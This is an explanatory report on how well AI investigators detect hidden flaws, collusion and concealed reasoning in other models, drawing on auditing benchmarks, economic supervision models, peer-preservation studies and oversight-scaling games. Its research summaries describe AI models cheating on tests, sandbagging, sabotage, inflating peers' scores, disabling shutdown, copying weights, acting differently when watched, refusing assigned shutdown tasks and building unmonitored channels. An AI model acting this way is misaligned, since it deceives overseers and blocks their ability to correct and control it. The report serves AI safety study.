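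The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the subject's instructions, hold conversations with it and use whatever extra tool the set-up provided. Once it had written 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), it had to submit its ten guesses.

Haiku 4.5 did best when a helper model wrote passages for the subject to continue, succeeding in 58.0% of runs compared with 35.5% by conversation alone. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When Haiku 4.5 had to write the inputs for the same three techniques itself, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with conversation alone.

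The helper model, also Haiku 4.5, wrote up to 100 varied scenarios at a time, and the investigator then read how the subject responded to them. These scenarios led the investigator to many of the hypotheses it had been missing, even though the model that wrote them was no stronger than the investigator. At least part of this blind spot therefore came from how Haiku 4.5 searched.

Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of subjects and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had stronger training against confession than the easiest, but it had also learned from conversations, while the easiest had learned from documents. The 29-point difference therefore can't be attributed to concealment training alone.

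The best tool's results help to separate the effect of concealment training from the effect of how the behaviour was implanted. On subjects that had learned from documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger, a difference of only 4 points. Because the four groups are the same size, its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on subjects that had learned from conversations, more than 50 points lower than on those that had learned from documents. When the investigator could only talk to the subjects, its success rates work out at about 37% after the weaker training and 34% after the stronger, which also suggests that concealment training had a small average effect.

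Stronger concealment training hurt the investigator's results more when the subject had learned from conversations and the investigator had extra tools. On those subjects, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with conversation alone, and no tool improved its results by more than 2.1 points.

The large effect of documents probably reflects the experiment's design more than the nature of real flaws. The best tool has the subject continue a passage of plain text, the same form in which the document-trained subjects learned about their behaviour. A model that picks up a bad habit gradually in ordinary training won't have read thousands of documents describing it. The lower rates on subjects that learned from conversations may be a better guide to real investigations, although those subjects were also trained on thousands of deliberate examples.

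### From evidence to the right guess

One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation, which the subject expressed only when discussing specific legislation. In the version that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the investigator, Haiku 4.5, found it in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone. A tool that lists interpretable features of the subject's activations raised this to 8 of 16, because features about AI governance prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. Two of the helper-model tools raised it to 15 of 16, so Haiku 4.5 could recognise the behaviour once something had suggested the topic.

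The subject that flattered Anthropic researchers is a similar case. The investigator rarely succeeded by conversation alone, but it did better with a tool that has the subject write the user's messages. The subject invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the subject treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the subject and 14 of 16 on another.

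Checking a hypothesis is usually easier than thinking of it, so repeated investigations should help. If each independent run has a 1-in-16 chance of producing the right guess, 36 runs give about a 90% chance that at least one will. But at an average of ten guesses per run, someone has to test 360 guesses, most of them wrong. Repetition also doesn't help find a behaviour that the investigator would never think of.

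Good evidence didn't always lead to a good verdict, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator had a tool for making the subject continue plain text, it never used it. When it could write the start of the subject's answer, it often chose words that the subject would probably have said anyway.

Other tools distracted the investigator. One provided summaries of conversations that Petri, the automated auditing tool, had already held with the subject. Investigators that read them questioned the subject about a third as often as those that could only talk to it, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They became better at finding a subject that deferred to users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at finding one that withheld information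 to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Overall, the summaries lowered the success rate to 30.9%. The tool meant to push subjects towards honesty did more harm, because it often led them to admit to misalignment they didn't have.

In some runs the investigator had the evidence and misread it. One subject grew increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy. Another subject cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The activation tool showed features related to the format of programming problems, yet investigators kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

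The researchers also missed a behaviour in their subjects until a later quality check, when an AI reviewer scanned 11,060 of the investigators' transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted. It found that some subjects finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message as well. This happened in about a fifth of the sampled transcripts, almost always with subjects that had the stronger concealment training. An error in the training data caused it. The team corrected the data, retrained those subjects and reran the experiments.

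*AuditBench* can't show how any of these failures depend on the capability gap, because Haiku 4.5 is the only investigator in its results. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make better use of raw tools, but they didn't test this. All 56 subjects had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often Haiku 4.5 would report flaws in a harmless model. Allowing ten guesses also makes the test easier than a real investigation, where a report of ten possible flaws would be of little use to a developer if nine were imaginary.

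### The hidden-objective game

Human investigators did well at an earlier version of this task. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training. For instance, if a reward model overrated recipes containing chocolate, the trained model would put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective.

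The hard part was again forming a hypothesis. Anyone can see chocolate in a recipe, but connecting it with other odd habits that have nothing to do with food takes an explanation. The three successful teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the unsuccessful team could only question the model. Four teams investigating one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and the model was not more capable than the people investigating it. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents because people can't repeat the investigation once they know the answer.

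### When the investigator makes the same mistakes

An investigator that shares the subject's mistaken belief will not notice when that belief leads to a wrong answer. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how often pairs of language models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. Mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

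Later that year, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. Using a rival company's model as the investigator may therefore help less than one would hope.

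This is the one blind spot that a capability gap might shrink. Suppose an investigator catches a subject's error exactly when it would have answered correctly itself. An equally strong investigator that shares 60% of the subject's errors catches 40% of them. A weaker investigator that gets 30% of all questions wrong, but whose errors are independent of the subject's, catches 70%. The weaker model is the better choice here, but only because its errors are independent. If it fails on every question the subject finds hard, it catches nothing.

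Most of this evidence concerns questions with known answers. Models with similar training could plausibly also share ideas about what behaviour is normal or permitted, and an investigator would then overlook conduct it would have engaged in itself. Correlated errors on exam questions don't establish this. Testing it would require a flaw shared by investigator and subject, but *AuditBench* planted flaws only in the subjects.

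### Information that only a stronger reader can use

*Steganography* is hiding a message inside text that looks innocent. Traditional detection methods compare suspicious text with text known to be clean. Nobody has a reliable clean sample of a model's reasoning, because choosing one would require already knowing which reasoning hides something. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) defines hidden information by what readers can do with it. For example, an encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use any of it.

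Anwar and colleagues compare two readers instead. The *receiver* may know how to decode the message, while the *sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the message. For each reader,

usable information = best average score with the message − best average score without it.

The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's usable information minus the sentinel's. Suppose both readers solve 40% of a set of programming problems unaided. With the subject's notes, the receiver solves 80% and the sentinel 50%. The receiver gains 40 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. The sentinel misses three quarters of what the receiver gains from the notes.

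This method can work even if the notes look normal, because it relies on the readers' results and not on anything odd in the text. But it needs a task with a score. It will detect notes that help a model solve programming problems, but it may miss notes about when to betray its developer if they don't affect any task the investigator thinks of setting.

A weaker investigator may also struggle to find a suitable sentinel. If the subject is the strongest model available, the only equally capable reader is a copy of it, and the copy may know the code. A weaker sentinel may gain less from the notes because they are difficult. A page of advanced mathematics would produce a large gap between a professor and a schoolchild even if it contained no code. When the investigator is weaker than the subject, a positive result therefore suggests that the investigator is missing something, but doesn't show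 that the subject meant to hide it.

Anwar and colleagues make the gap depend on the sentinel's abilities, so the same text can hide information from one reader and not from another. A subject hiding a message therefore has to match its concealment to the investigator. A code that defeats Haiku 4.5 might be obvious to a stronger model, or to one trained on similar text. A developer can make the subject's task harder by keeping the investigator's identity secret or by using several investigators with different strengths. The subject could write for the strongest reader it can imagine, but more elaborate concealment is harder to produce. Earlier studies reviewed by Anwar and colleagues found that models told to reason in a simple code can do so, but less well when the text they have to produce is more complex.

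There is little sign yet of frontier models hiding their reasoning in ordinary or unrelated text unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of such hidden reasoning, but it does report that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down anything incriminating.

### Reasoning that the subject never writes down

A model under investigation doesn't need to write its reasoning in code if it can work something out without writing. In tests published in December 2026, the AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without any written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The earlier models reached about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems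 are for a person, not how long the models took.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and gives a similar but less certain picture. Researchers told Astra to answer immediately on 37 benchmarks, then estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. They estimated 8 minutes to 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. Their estimate for the older GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, but the interval ran from under 1 minute to 62 minutes.

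The benchmarks were too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of them. To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This cut their central estimate for the short-answer tasks from 150 minutes to 19. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption, which is reasonable because Astra failed most of the harder puzzles, including some that take people only minutes.

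On the same assumptions, the length of task Astra can complete falls to about a minute and a half if it must succeed 80% of the time rather than half the time. A hidden plan that depended on solving five separate problems, each with a 50% chance of success, would work about 3% of the time. Readers of the study disagreed about the danger. One argued that even four minutes of human-equivalent thought is enough for a model to consider escaping and choose harmless-looking ways to explore the possibility, and that it can think such thoughts repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 minutes to an hour is too little for serious long-term planning against competent monitoring, but found the trend extremely worrying.

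Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. At that rate, going from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes would take two to four years. Both estimates are uncertain, so the jump may be smaller, but the AI Security Institute's figures also suggest a sharp increase.

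A monitoring test in the Astra study measured how much sabotage a reviewer catches with and without access to an agent's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the agent's work with a threshold set to wrongly flag 1.5% of innocent cases. It caught 99% of the sabotage when it could read both the reasoning and the actions, but only 54% when it could read the actions alone. GPT-5.5 caught 99% and 56%, so the stronger reviewer did no better when the reasoning was missing. Neither reviewer wrote any reasoning of its own before judging, and a more careful review might have caught more.

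Recent models were also better than earlier ones at omitting particular content from their reasoning when the Institute told them to, according to 凤凰网科技. They still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the test used explicit instructions, it doesn't show how often models do this unprompted. In its own tests, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

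A model may also write down little of its reasoning without intending to deceive. According to Help Net Security, the Institute doesn't think the models that cheated on its cybersecurity tasks were trying to deceive anyone, even though they often didn't reason about the cheating in writing. An OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, reported by the Russian business magazine Инк, attributes the decline in written reasoning partly to design, training methods and the wish to save computing power. In some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at getting past monitors.

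When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, however, the model could use the same abilities to sandbag without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The risk will extend to more demanding tasks if models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

A developer can recover some of the missing evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power overall. Asking the subject follow-up questions and showing the monitor the subject's reasoning about them also helped. These questions may lead a cooperative subject to write down what it left out the first time, but an adversarial subject can again choose what to write.

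## Collusion between the subject and its investigator

*Collusion* means that an investigator knowingly departs from its task in the subject's favour, for example by omitting a flaw it found from its report to the developer. More time, better tools and more realistic tests can make up for part of a capability gap by helping an investigator find flaws, but they do not ensure that it reports them.

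### Four investigators and one false report

Suppose a subject writes a program that sends customers' records to an outside server, and four investigators each report that the program is safe. The first believes, as the subject does, that the server belongs to the customers' bank. The second approves the code because the code looks like something it would have written. The third notices the transfer, asks about it and accepts the subject's false explanation. The fourth knows what the program does and keeps quiet so that the developer won't retrain the subject.

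| Why the investigator reports no problem | Does it know the report is false? | What might correct the report |
|---|---|---|
| It shares the subject's mistaken belief | No | Telling it who owns the server |
| It favours work like its own | No | Having another model rewrite the code in a different style |
| The subject talked it into a mistake | No | Showing it the code without the subject's explanation |
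| It is covering for the subject | Yes | Making silence less attractive |

Only the investigator that covers for the subject is colluding. The corrections in the table don't reliably identify it, because it may also change its report once the developer points to the server, when staying silent would look suspicious. Better evidence is a sign that the investigator knew about the transfer, such as reasoning text that mentions it followed by a report that leaves it out.

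Unlike collusion in the everyday sense, collusion as defined here doesn't require an agreement between two parties. An investigator can therefore collude with a subject that hasn't asked it to and doesn't know about it. An investigator that openly refuses to grade a subject also departs from its task, but the developer can see the refusal and use another investigator.

### What collusion requires

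A deal between two models is difficult to arrange. The subject has to judge whether the investigator is willing to collude, since an honest one would report the offer. The two models need a shared interest or something to exchange. They also need some reason to trust each other, because an investigator that stays silent can't force the subject to return the favour later. They then have to agree on what to hide and keep their accounts consistent without the developer noticing.

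A one-sided cover-up requires much less than collusion, because an investigator that already wants the subject to pass can leave out evidence against it without recognising, trusting or coordinating with a partner.

Models have some ability to recognise their own text. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models recognised and favoured their own outputs, and that models with stronger recognition showed stronger favouritism. But this recognition may be crude, because in an earlier study cited by *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), models judged authorship mainly by quality. An investigator that mistook any good answer for its own would be bad at identifying a model to collude with.

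### When silence pays

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published 1986) models a *principal* who can't observe an *agent's* work and hires a *supervisor* to report on it. For example, a manager might hire a foreman to report on a worker, or a bank might hire an auditor to report on a firm it is buying. In an AI investigation, the developer is the principal, the investigator is the supervisor and the subject is the agent.

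In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer checks a sample. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. If the worker and the engineer cannot make secret deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the owner can base the worker's pay on the engineer's reports.

Secret deals between the engineer and the worker defeat this arrangement. An engineer on a fixed wage loses nothing by hiding faults, so even a small favour from the worker is enough to persuade the engineer to hide them. In this deliberately extreme example, the reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

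The owner can restore honesty by paying extra for evidence of faults. Let *R* be the extra reward for reporting a flaw, and *G* what the agent gains if the flaw stays hidden. Later versions of the model also allow for secret favours being worth less to the person who receives them than to the person who gives them, so let *k* be the share of the value that survives. The supervisor stays honest if

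*R* ≥ *kG*.

Suppose hiding a flaw is worth 100 to a subject, and favours lose 40% of their value in reaching the investigator. The subject can then offer the investigator at most 60, so a reward of 60 for accurately reporting the flaw keeps the investigator honest. If one investigation in 20 finds a flaw, the reward averages 3 per investigation.

Spot checks can reduce the reward needed to prevent a cover-up. If a second examiner would expose a cover-up a quarter of the time, and the investigator's penalty for exposure is 120, the expected penalty is 30 and the reward need only be 30. Rewarding the investigator for finding flaws also gives it an incentive to invent them. The 1986 version avoids this problem by assuming that a supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it, so the rule suits flaws that somebody else can confirm.

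Tirole also argues that long relationships make secret deals easier to enforce, because each side can return favors later. This could explain why firms bring in outside consultants and why some governments move officials between posts. The equivalent for AI models is an investigator that keeps no memory of a subject and won't investigate it again.

### Reward and payment for an AI model

A developer can reward an investigating model in training for accurate reports about model organisms with known flaws, which is the nearest equivalent to paying it a wage. This reward shapes the investigator's habits in advance, whereas a wage gives a supervisor something to gain from each report. An investigator could keep its full reward by reporting honestly whenever it recognised a model organism, and still cover for real subjects. The developer could instead promise the investigator something it wants,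 but would have to know what that is, and the investigator would have to believe the promise.

A subject also has difficulty rewarding an investigator for colluding. It might offer to grade the investigator leniently when their roles are reversed, or to look after the investigator's interests once it has more freedom. Both offers depend on opportunities that the developer may never give the subject.

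An investigator that shares the subject's aims doesn't need a bribe to collude. If it cares about the subject's success as much as the subject does, hiding the flaw is worth the full 100 to it, and a reward of 60 no longer keeps it honest. The two also avoid the cost and risk of making a secret deal. Shared aims are therefore a more plausible cause of collusion between AI models than bribery.

A developer can also reduce what the subject stands to gain from colluding. Kahn (2026) notes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Anthropic promises, in its constitution for Claude, to try to preserve the weights of retired models. A model that believes this has less reason to fear a bad report, although the promise doesn't address any other aims it may have. Kahn also suggests that the promise might give Claude the idea that preventing deletion is important.

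### Graders that favour their own work

A model used as a grader may unknowingly be lenient towards its own answers or those of related models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models grade their own and each other's answers against yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. They measured how often each grader marked failed criteria as met, then divided its rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

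On a programming benchmark, eight of the twelve graders had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest, about 20, but it was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio compares two small error rates. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a margin of error that included 1, meaning no bias. Graders also showed some favouritism towards other models from their own family. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and the quality of the graders mattered more than their variety.

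Much apparent favouritism may be uncertainty. A grader that got a question wrong is often unsure of the right answer, and may choose its own wrong answer for that reason alone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader chose the other model's answer as often as it had chosen its own, its preference did not depend on authorship.

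Errors that judges also made on other models' answers explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference in four earlier sets of experiments. On one dataset, for example, a small Llama 3.1 model gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of being the better ones, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), projects scored about 9 percentage points higher when graded by the model that wrote them. General leniency explains some of this gap, since models that graded their own work generously also tended to grade other models' work generously. A developer who uses a copy of the subject as the investigator can expect it to be somewhat lenient, but this leniency is weak evidence that the copy would knowingly cover anything up.

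### Peer preservation

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which University of California researchers published online in spring 2026, comes closer to showing collusion. The researchers use *peer preservation* to mean one model acting to protect another from shutdown. They tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. The paper's first version left out Opus 4.5.

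Each model played a "critic agent" at an invented company, where it either assessed another AI agent, its peer, or managed the server that held the peer's weights. In one task, the critic scored 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers had chosen to be so poor that an honest score would lead the company to shut the peer down. In another, the critic graded a year of financial results that deserved the lowest mark, and that mark would also lead to a shutdown. Nobody told the critic to protect its peer. It learned about its past dealings with the peer from a company file, its instructions or a stored memory.

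The researchers looked for four kinds of misbehaviour: inflating the peer's score, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying the peer's weights to another server, and complying only under observation. Every model protected its peer in at least some of these ways. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%, according to Kahn. These rates of tampering and copying don't measure how often a critic would write a false report, which is the behaviour that matters most in an investigation.

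Critics protected peers with a good record most, but they also protected peers that they recognised as uncooperative. In the file, a good peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral peer 5.2 and a bad peer 2.1.

The researchers sometimes told the critic that people were watching and would retrain or replace it if it disobeyed, and sometimes that nobody was watching. Some critics graded honestly or carried out the shutdown when they thought people were watching, but protected the peer when they thought nobody was. A developer who checks an investigator's honesty only while visibly supervising it could therefore get a misleading result.

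Some of this behaviour fits the definition of collusion, because the critics seem to have known what they were doing. The researchers gave them a scratch pad and told them nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash used it to weigh accurate scores against protecting its partner, and Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right. In a later replication, Kimi K2.5 noted the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead in 99% of the runs where it misbehaved, according to another model's classification of its reasoning. The peers took no part, so the collusion was one-sided.

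Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused openly instead. It called the shutdown unethical, argued that the peer deserved an appeal and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it.

### What the critics' behaviour means

Critics doubt that the study is good evidence about real deployments. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), the models may have recognised the scenario as artificial and played the part it seemed to call for. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect models trained on human writing to protect others, because people do. Other critics object to describing the models in human terms at all. Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, replied that its term for the behaviour describes an outcome and doesn't imply that the models are motivated to save their peers.

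The researchers list role-play, patterns copied from training data and an overly broad idea of harm as possible explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that they also raise the possibility of a general reluctance to harm other agents, or something like solidarity among AI models. The replication gives some reason to doubt the solidarity explanation, because the models protected a human employee who would lose their job about as much as they protected an AI peer.

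Research at Google DeepMind gives another reason for doubt. Researchers there studied the earlier finding that models scheme to avoid their own shutdown, and attributed it largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, scheming almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not include any. Her team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied a peer's weights in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which companies use to run real agents. The tools were realistic, but the company and the threatened peer were still invented.

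An investigator that inflates a score because it is playing a role misleads the developer as much as one that does so out of loyalty to the subject. The reason still matters for predicting when the inflation will recur. If the investigator inflates scores only when given a story about a colleague facing deletion, the developer can leave the story out. If the investigator shares the subject's aims, hiding the consequences of its verdict may not help, because it could guess them.

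The study also didn't test how a capability gap affects protection. In the replication, larger models in the Qwen3.5 family tended to protect their peers less, though the rate didn't fall with every increase in size. If this pattern held for other models, a weaker investigator could be more inclined to protect the subject as well as easier to fool, but one family of models is weak evidence.

### Looking for collusion inside the model

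If colluding models write nothing suspicious, a developer can use probes to look for signs of collusion in their activations. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Rose, Cullen and colleagues trained probes on simulated committees in which some members had secret instructions to collude, then tested them on a card game in which players cooperated secretly. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, depending on the model. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 cases, even when given examples.

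In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, showed that such scores can be misleading. They simulated committees of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, which discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Some members received a secret instruction to steer the group towards an option that the evidence didn't support. Three features of the usual tests had made collusion look easy to detect:

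- **The tests came after the vote.** A simple rule that flags anyone who voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990, but it detects nothing before the vote.
- **Only the colluders had secret instructions.** Mohsin and Rahman added members who received the same instruction and refused it. The published type of probe couldn't tell them from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46.
- **The transcripts contained little to find.** In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote, so beating a monitor that reads the discussion proved less than it seemed to.

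Their own best probe caught 86% of attempts before the vote while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent groups. But it relied mostly on the presence of the instruction. Removing the instruction and private messages from the text the model processed lowered the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers from 1.00 to 0.61.

Mohsin and Rahman gave many members the same instruction and let them choose whether to follow it, so that a probe could be trained on the decision itself. The probe caught 45% of attempts with a false alarm rate of 1%, and 24% with a rate of 0.1%. Training it on more members who had joined in didn't help, and its worst false alarms came from members who had innocently agreed on something in private. If one investigation in 1,000 involved collusion, about one alarm in 23 would be genuine at the 1% rate.

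The probe might still be useful for choosing which investigations to repeat, but it is unclear how well it would work on an investigator that colludes for its own reasons. Mohsin and Rahman also tested their probe on released records of models that had colluded without instructions, and it did no better than chance. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 on the same records, because those models discussed their collusion openly. Rose and colleagues found that their probes partly generalized to uninstructed collusion, including in a setting where the transcripts of only 2 of 229 collusive episodes mentioned the coordination.

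### Copies, relatives and strangers

Using a copy of the subject as the investigator closes the capability gap, but a copy is also the investigator most likely to share the subject's aims. Suppose a developer examines 1,000 models, of which 50 are scheming, and each schemer's copy covers for it. The copies would give the right verdict on 95% of the models but catch none of the schemers. An older, unrelated model that recognised half of the schemers would catch 25.

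A good average record is therefore poor evidence that a copy will report honestly, because it fails to do so in exactly the cases that matter. How often it fails depends on what the subject wants. If the subject wants a particular outcome in the world, a copy wants the same outcome and gains by not reporting the subject. But a copy of a subject that wants its own survival might care only about itself and report honestly.

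Models can share traits without being copies of each other. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to the trait. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data.

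The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this. If both start from the same weights, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever those outputs are about. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed this kind of transfer down a lineage of models to the tenth generation and reported that the trait decayed only slowly.

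A developer who trains an investigator on the subject's output could pass on the subject's aims even after checking the data and finding nothing wrong. The risk is greatest when the investigator and the subject share a base model. Reading the subject's transcripts during an investigation is different because it doesn't change the investigator's weights.

An unrelated investigator avoids this route and has less reason to help the subject pass, but it may be weaker and easier to mislead. It doesn't have to be much weaker if rival developers cooperate. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models with their own in-house evaluations in early summer 2025. Even then, the judgements may not be fully independent, because different companies' models tend to make the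 same mistakes.

### Whether diverse investigators can prevent collusion

K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can readily prevent collusion, even among very capable systems that they don't trust. A conspiracy to deceive is fragile because it depends on every participant staying silent, and one honest report can expose it. Developers can weaken it further by using many systems with different abilities, knowledge and roles, and by denying them shared memories and private channels. People could then rely on the group's findings without trusting any single member.

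Tirole's condition shows why having more investigators makes collusion harder. In the example above, the subject could offer one investigator favours worth 60. If five investigators could each expose the flaw, the subject would have to divide those favours among all five to keep them silent, and could offer each only 12. Any reward above 12 would then make it worthwhile for an investigator to report the flaw. But adding investigators helps only when the subject has to divide what it offers. If the investigators share the subject's aims, its success is worth the full 100 to each of them, however many there are.

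Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that such arrangements would hold for sufficiently advanced systems. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that these systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and would in effect act as a single agent. Two copies of the same model could do this easily, even if kept apart, because each could predict the other by working out what it would do in the same position.

Some evidence suggests that models can coordinate without an agreement. Rose and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models setting prices for competing sellers settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. But sellers in a market can repeatedly see and respond to each other's prices. An investigator that examines a subject once, with no memory of earlier meetings, has no such chance to learn what the subject will do.

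Separation can also fail in practice. Rose and colleagues describe a 2026 security incident in which OpenAI's agents, meant to stay inside isolated test environments, built unmonitored channels to one another and coordinated attacks on outsiders. Drexler's argument depends on effective barriers, and stronger models may be better at getting around them.

A capability gap may make it harder for the subject and investigator to make a deal. A strong subject may accurately predict what a weaker investigator will do, but the investigator can't predict the subject as well, so it has little reason to trust a promise to return the favor later. Coordination in which each model reasons about what the other will do is most plausible between equally capable models, especially copies. A much stronger subject would probably find it easier to deceive a weak, unrelated investigator than to recruit it.

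## How success changes with the size of the gap

How easily a strong model can deceive a weak investigator depends partly on how fast the investigator's chances of success fall as the gap between them widens. Several research groups have measured this by pairing models of different strengths. A few have also had the same weak judge assess both honest and dishonest strong models, to test whether the gap does more harm when the stronger model is trying to mislead.

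### From rating points to odds

In the games that Engels and colleagues studied, an overseer plays the investigator's part and an evader plays the subject's. If *E*<sub>G</sub> is the overseer's rating at the game and *E*<sub>H</sub> is the evader's, the overseer's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

At equal ratings the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of games when it is 200 points behind, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800. Under the formula, the overseer's chance of winning falls gradually as the gap grows and never reaches zero, so the formula can't represent a threshold where that chance suddenly drops.

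These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues relate them to general capability *g* using the two-plateau curve described earlier. Between the plateaus, skill follows the line *E*<sub>1</sub> + α(*g* − *g*<sub>1</sub>), where *g*<sub>1</sub> is the minimum capability the game requires and *E*<sub>1</sub> is the skill of a model at that level.

The slope α is the number of points of skill that each point of general capability adds. Suppose overseers and evaders lie on the same line with a slope of 0.5. A 400-point gap in general capability is then a 200-point gap in skill at the game, and the overseer wins 24% of the time instead of 9%.

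### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues fitted such lines to four games. The last column gives their estimate of the overseer's chance of success when the evader is 400 points ahead in general capability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | How skill changes with general capability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret enemy among them | Rises for both sides, faster for the villagers | 13.5% |
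| Debate | A judge reads three rounds of argument and picks the right answer | Rises for the judge, flat for the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a hidden fault | Nearly flat for the reviewer, steep for the model planting the fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping an invented company | Rises for the monitor, flat for the AI | 9.4% |

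At a gap of 400 points, the debate judge does only slightly better than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time. In the other three games, a player acting at random almost never wins, so debate's higher success rate doesn't mean that it is the best result.

All four figures are extrapolations. The general ratings of the models in the study run from 1,103 for a small Llama model to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o, so no two players were more than 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond that range and assumed neither side plateaus. The figure for Backdoor Code depends heavily on this assumption. In the games they ran, even the strongest evaders did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest reviewers.

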